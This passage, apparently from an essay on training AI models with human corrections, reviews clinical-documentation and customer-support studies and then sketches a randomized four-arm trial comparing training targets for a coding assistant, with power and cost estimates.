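Training on all the edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but less faithful to the records. A developer who measured only their overlap with clinicians' summaries would have missed the loss of accuracy. Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain in overlap with little or no loss of accuracy. In a small check, nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all the edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained only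 on supported edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

Jeong and colleagues also trained models on the clinicians' own summaries, which are fixed human data, and found similar trends. But this is weak evidence on whether corrections are better than fixed data, because GPT-5.5 had copied the content of its edits from those same summaries. Real clinicians editing a draft might have corrected different things. Also, nobody used the trained models for real work.

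Live systems outside coding do learn from corrections, but their published results don't isolate the effect. *KnowBench* (2026) evaluates a system from the company Knowtex that drafts clinical notes and trains on every correction. Clinicians kept 96.8% to 98.9% of the generated text, depending on their specialty and excluding formatting changes. This share is the training signal, the benchmark and the product's goal, which the paper presents as a strength, but it would also rise if clinicians read less carefully. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment often sent flawed drafts unedited, so high retention alone is weak evidence of good notes.

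*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which Airbnb collected more explicit feedback from its customer-support staff. They chose between replies, explained why they did or didn't use one, and marked which help articles were relevant or missing. Airbnb could then retrain the system every few weeks instead of every few months. The share of relevant articles that appeared in the system's top 75 results rose by 11.7%, and the share of its top eight results that were relevant rose by 14.8%. Staff gave this feedback as labels, so the pilot is better evidence for training on fresh feedback in general than for training on edits.

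Training on fixed data has had some success in clinical notes too. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* describes a model fine-tuned on therapists' old progress notes, each paired with a synthetic set of rough notes. Its notes matched or beat manually written ones on every measure of quality. It did not save a significant amount of time, apparently because therapists kept writing long rough notes instead of letting the model expand short ones. Training on corrections might not have fixed that, since the problem was how therapists used the tool.

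Random assignment is feasible in hospitals, at least on a small scale. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a trial in Kyoto in which 17 physicians either edited AI drafts or wrote documents from scratch for six simulated patients. Editing saved 59 seconds per discharge summary on average, but the margin of error ranged from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. The trial tested a workflow rather than a source of training data, but it produced human corrections, independent human documents and unedited AI drafts for the same patients, the kind of material needed to compare training targets.

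### A fair comparison

A better trial would keep the contexts the same and change only the targets. Suppose a company samples 50,000 contexts from one month of use and trains four copies of one model:

| Training targets | Where each target comes from | Likely target for the database request |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A paid programmer who sees the context but not the proposal | DELETE |
| Teacher | A stronger model | DELETE |
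| All final versions | The user, including proposals left unchanged | UPDATE |
| True corrections | The user, only where the final version differs from the proposal | UPDATE |

If training on teacher targets worked as well as training on all final versions, real contexts would be enough and the users' answers would add little. If final versions worked better than static targets, that would support the claim that people write better targets when they see a proposal and are responsible for the result. Comparing all final versions with true corrections would show whether accepted proposals help the model or only teach it to repeat itself.

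The model trained on true corrections can't use all the same contexts as the other models. If users changed 20,000 of the 50,000 proposals, the company would have to repeat those samples or collect 30,000 more corrections. Either way, the model would be trained on harder situations than the other models, and any advantage could come from the situations instead of the corrections. Comparing it with a fifth model, trained on teacher targets for only the corrected contexts, would separate the two effects.

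Everything else should be equal, including the trimming, the share of empty samples and the version of the editor. The company should also adjust the models so that they show about the same number of suggestions, or at least report how many each one shows. It should randomly assign whole teams to the models, because colleagues work on the same files and a bug from one person's suggestion may turn up in another's code.

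The outcomes should include accepted suggestions per user, text retained after five minutes and after 30 days, and later defects. To track defects, the company could measure how much accepted code needs a bug fix within 90 days and count the bugs in all of each team's code. It should choose the main comparisons before the trial starts, because four models alone make six pairs to compare.

Defects are rare, so a trial needs a lot of data to detect a change in their rate. Each arm needs roughly 160,000 accepted suggestions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% in the share that need a fix. A four-arm trial on a product as busy as CodeBuddy would get about 680,000 requests per arm each day. If one request in ten produced a visible suggestion and users accepted 30% of those, each arm would reach 160,000 in about eight days. The real trial would have to run several times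 longer because suggestions to the same team aren't independent, and the company would then have to wait for the bugs to surface.

At two minutes each, the static targets would take about 1,700 hours of paid work. They would also raise a confidentiality problem, because outside programmers would have to read the company's private code. If the company used its own staff instead, they might know about the audits and write the UPDATE themselves.
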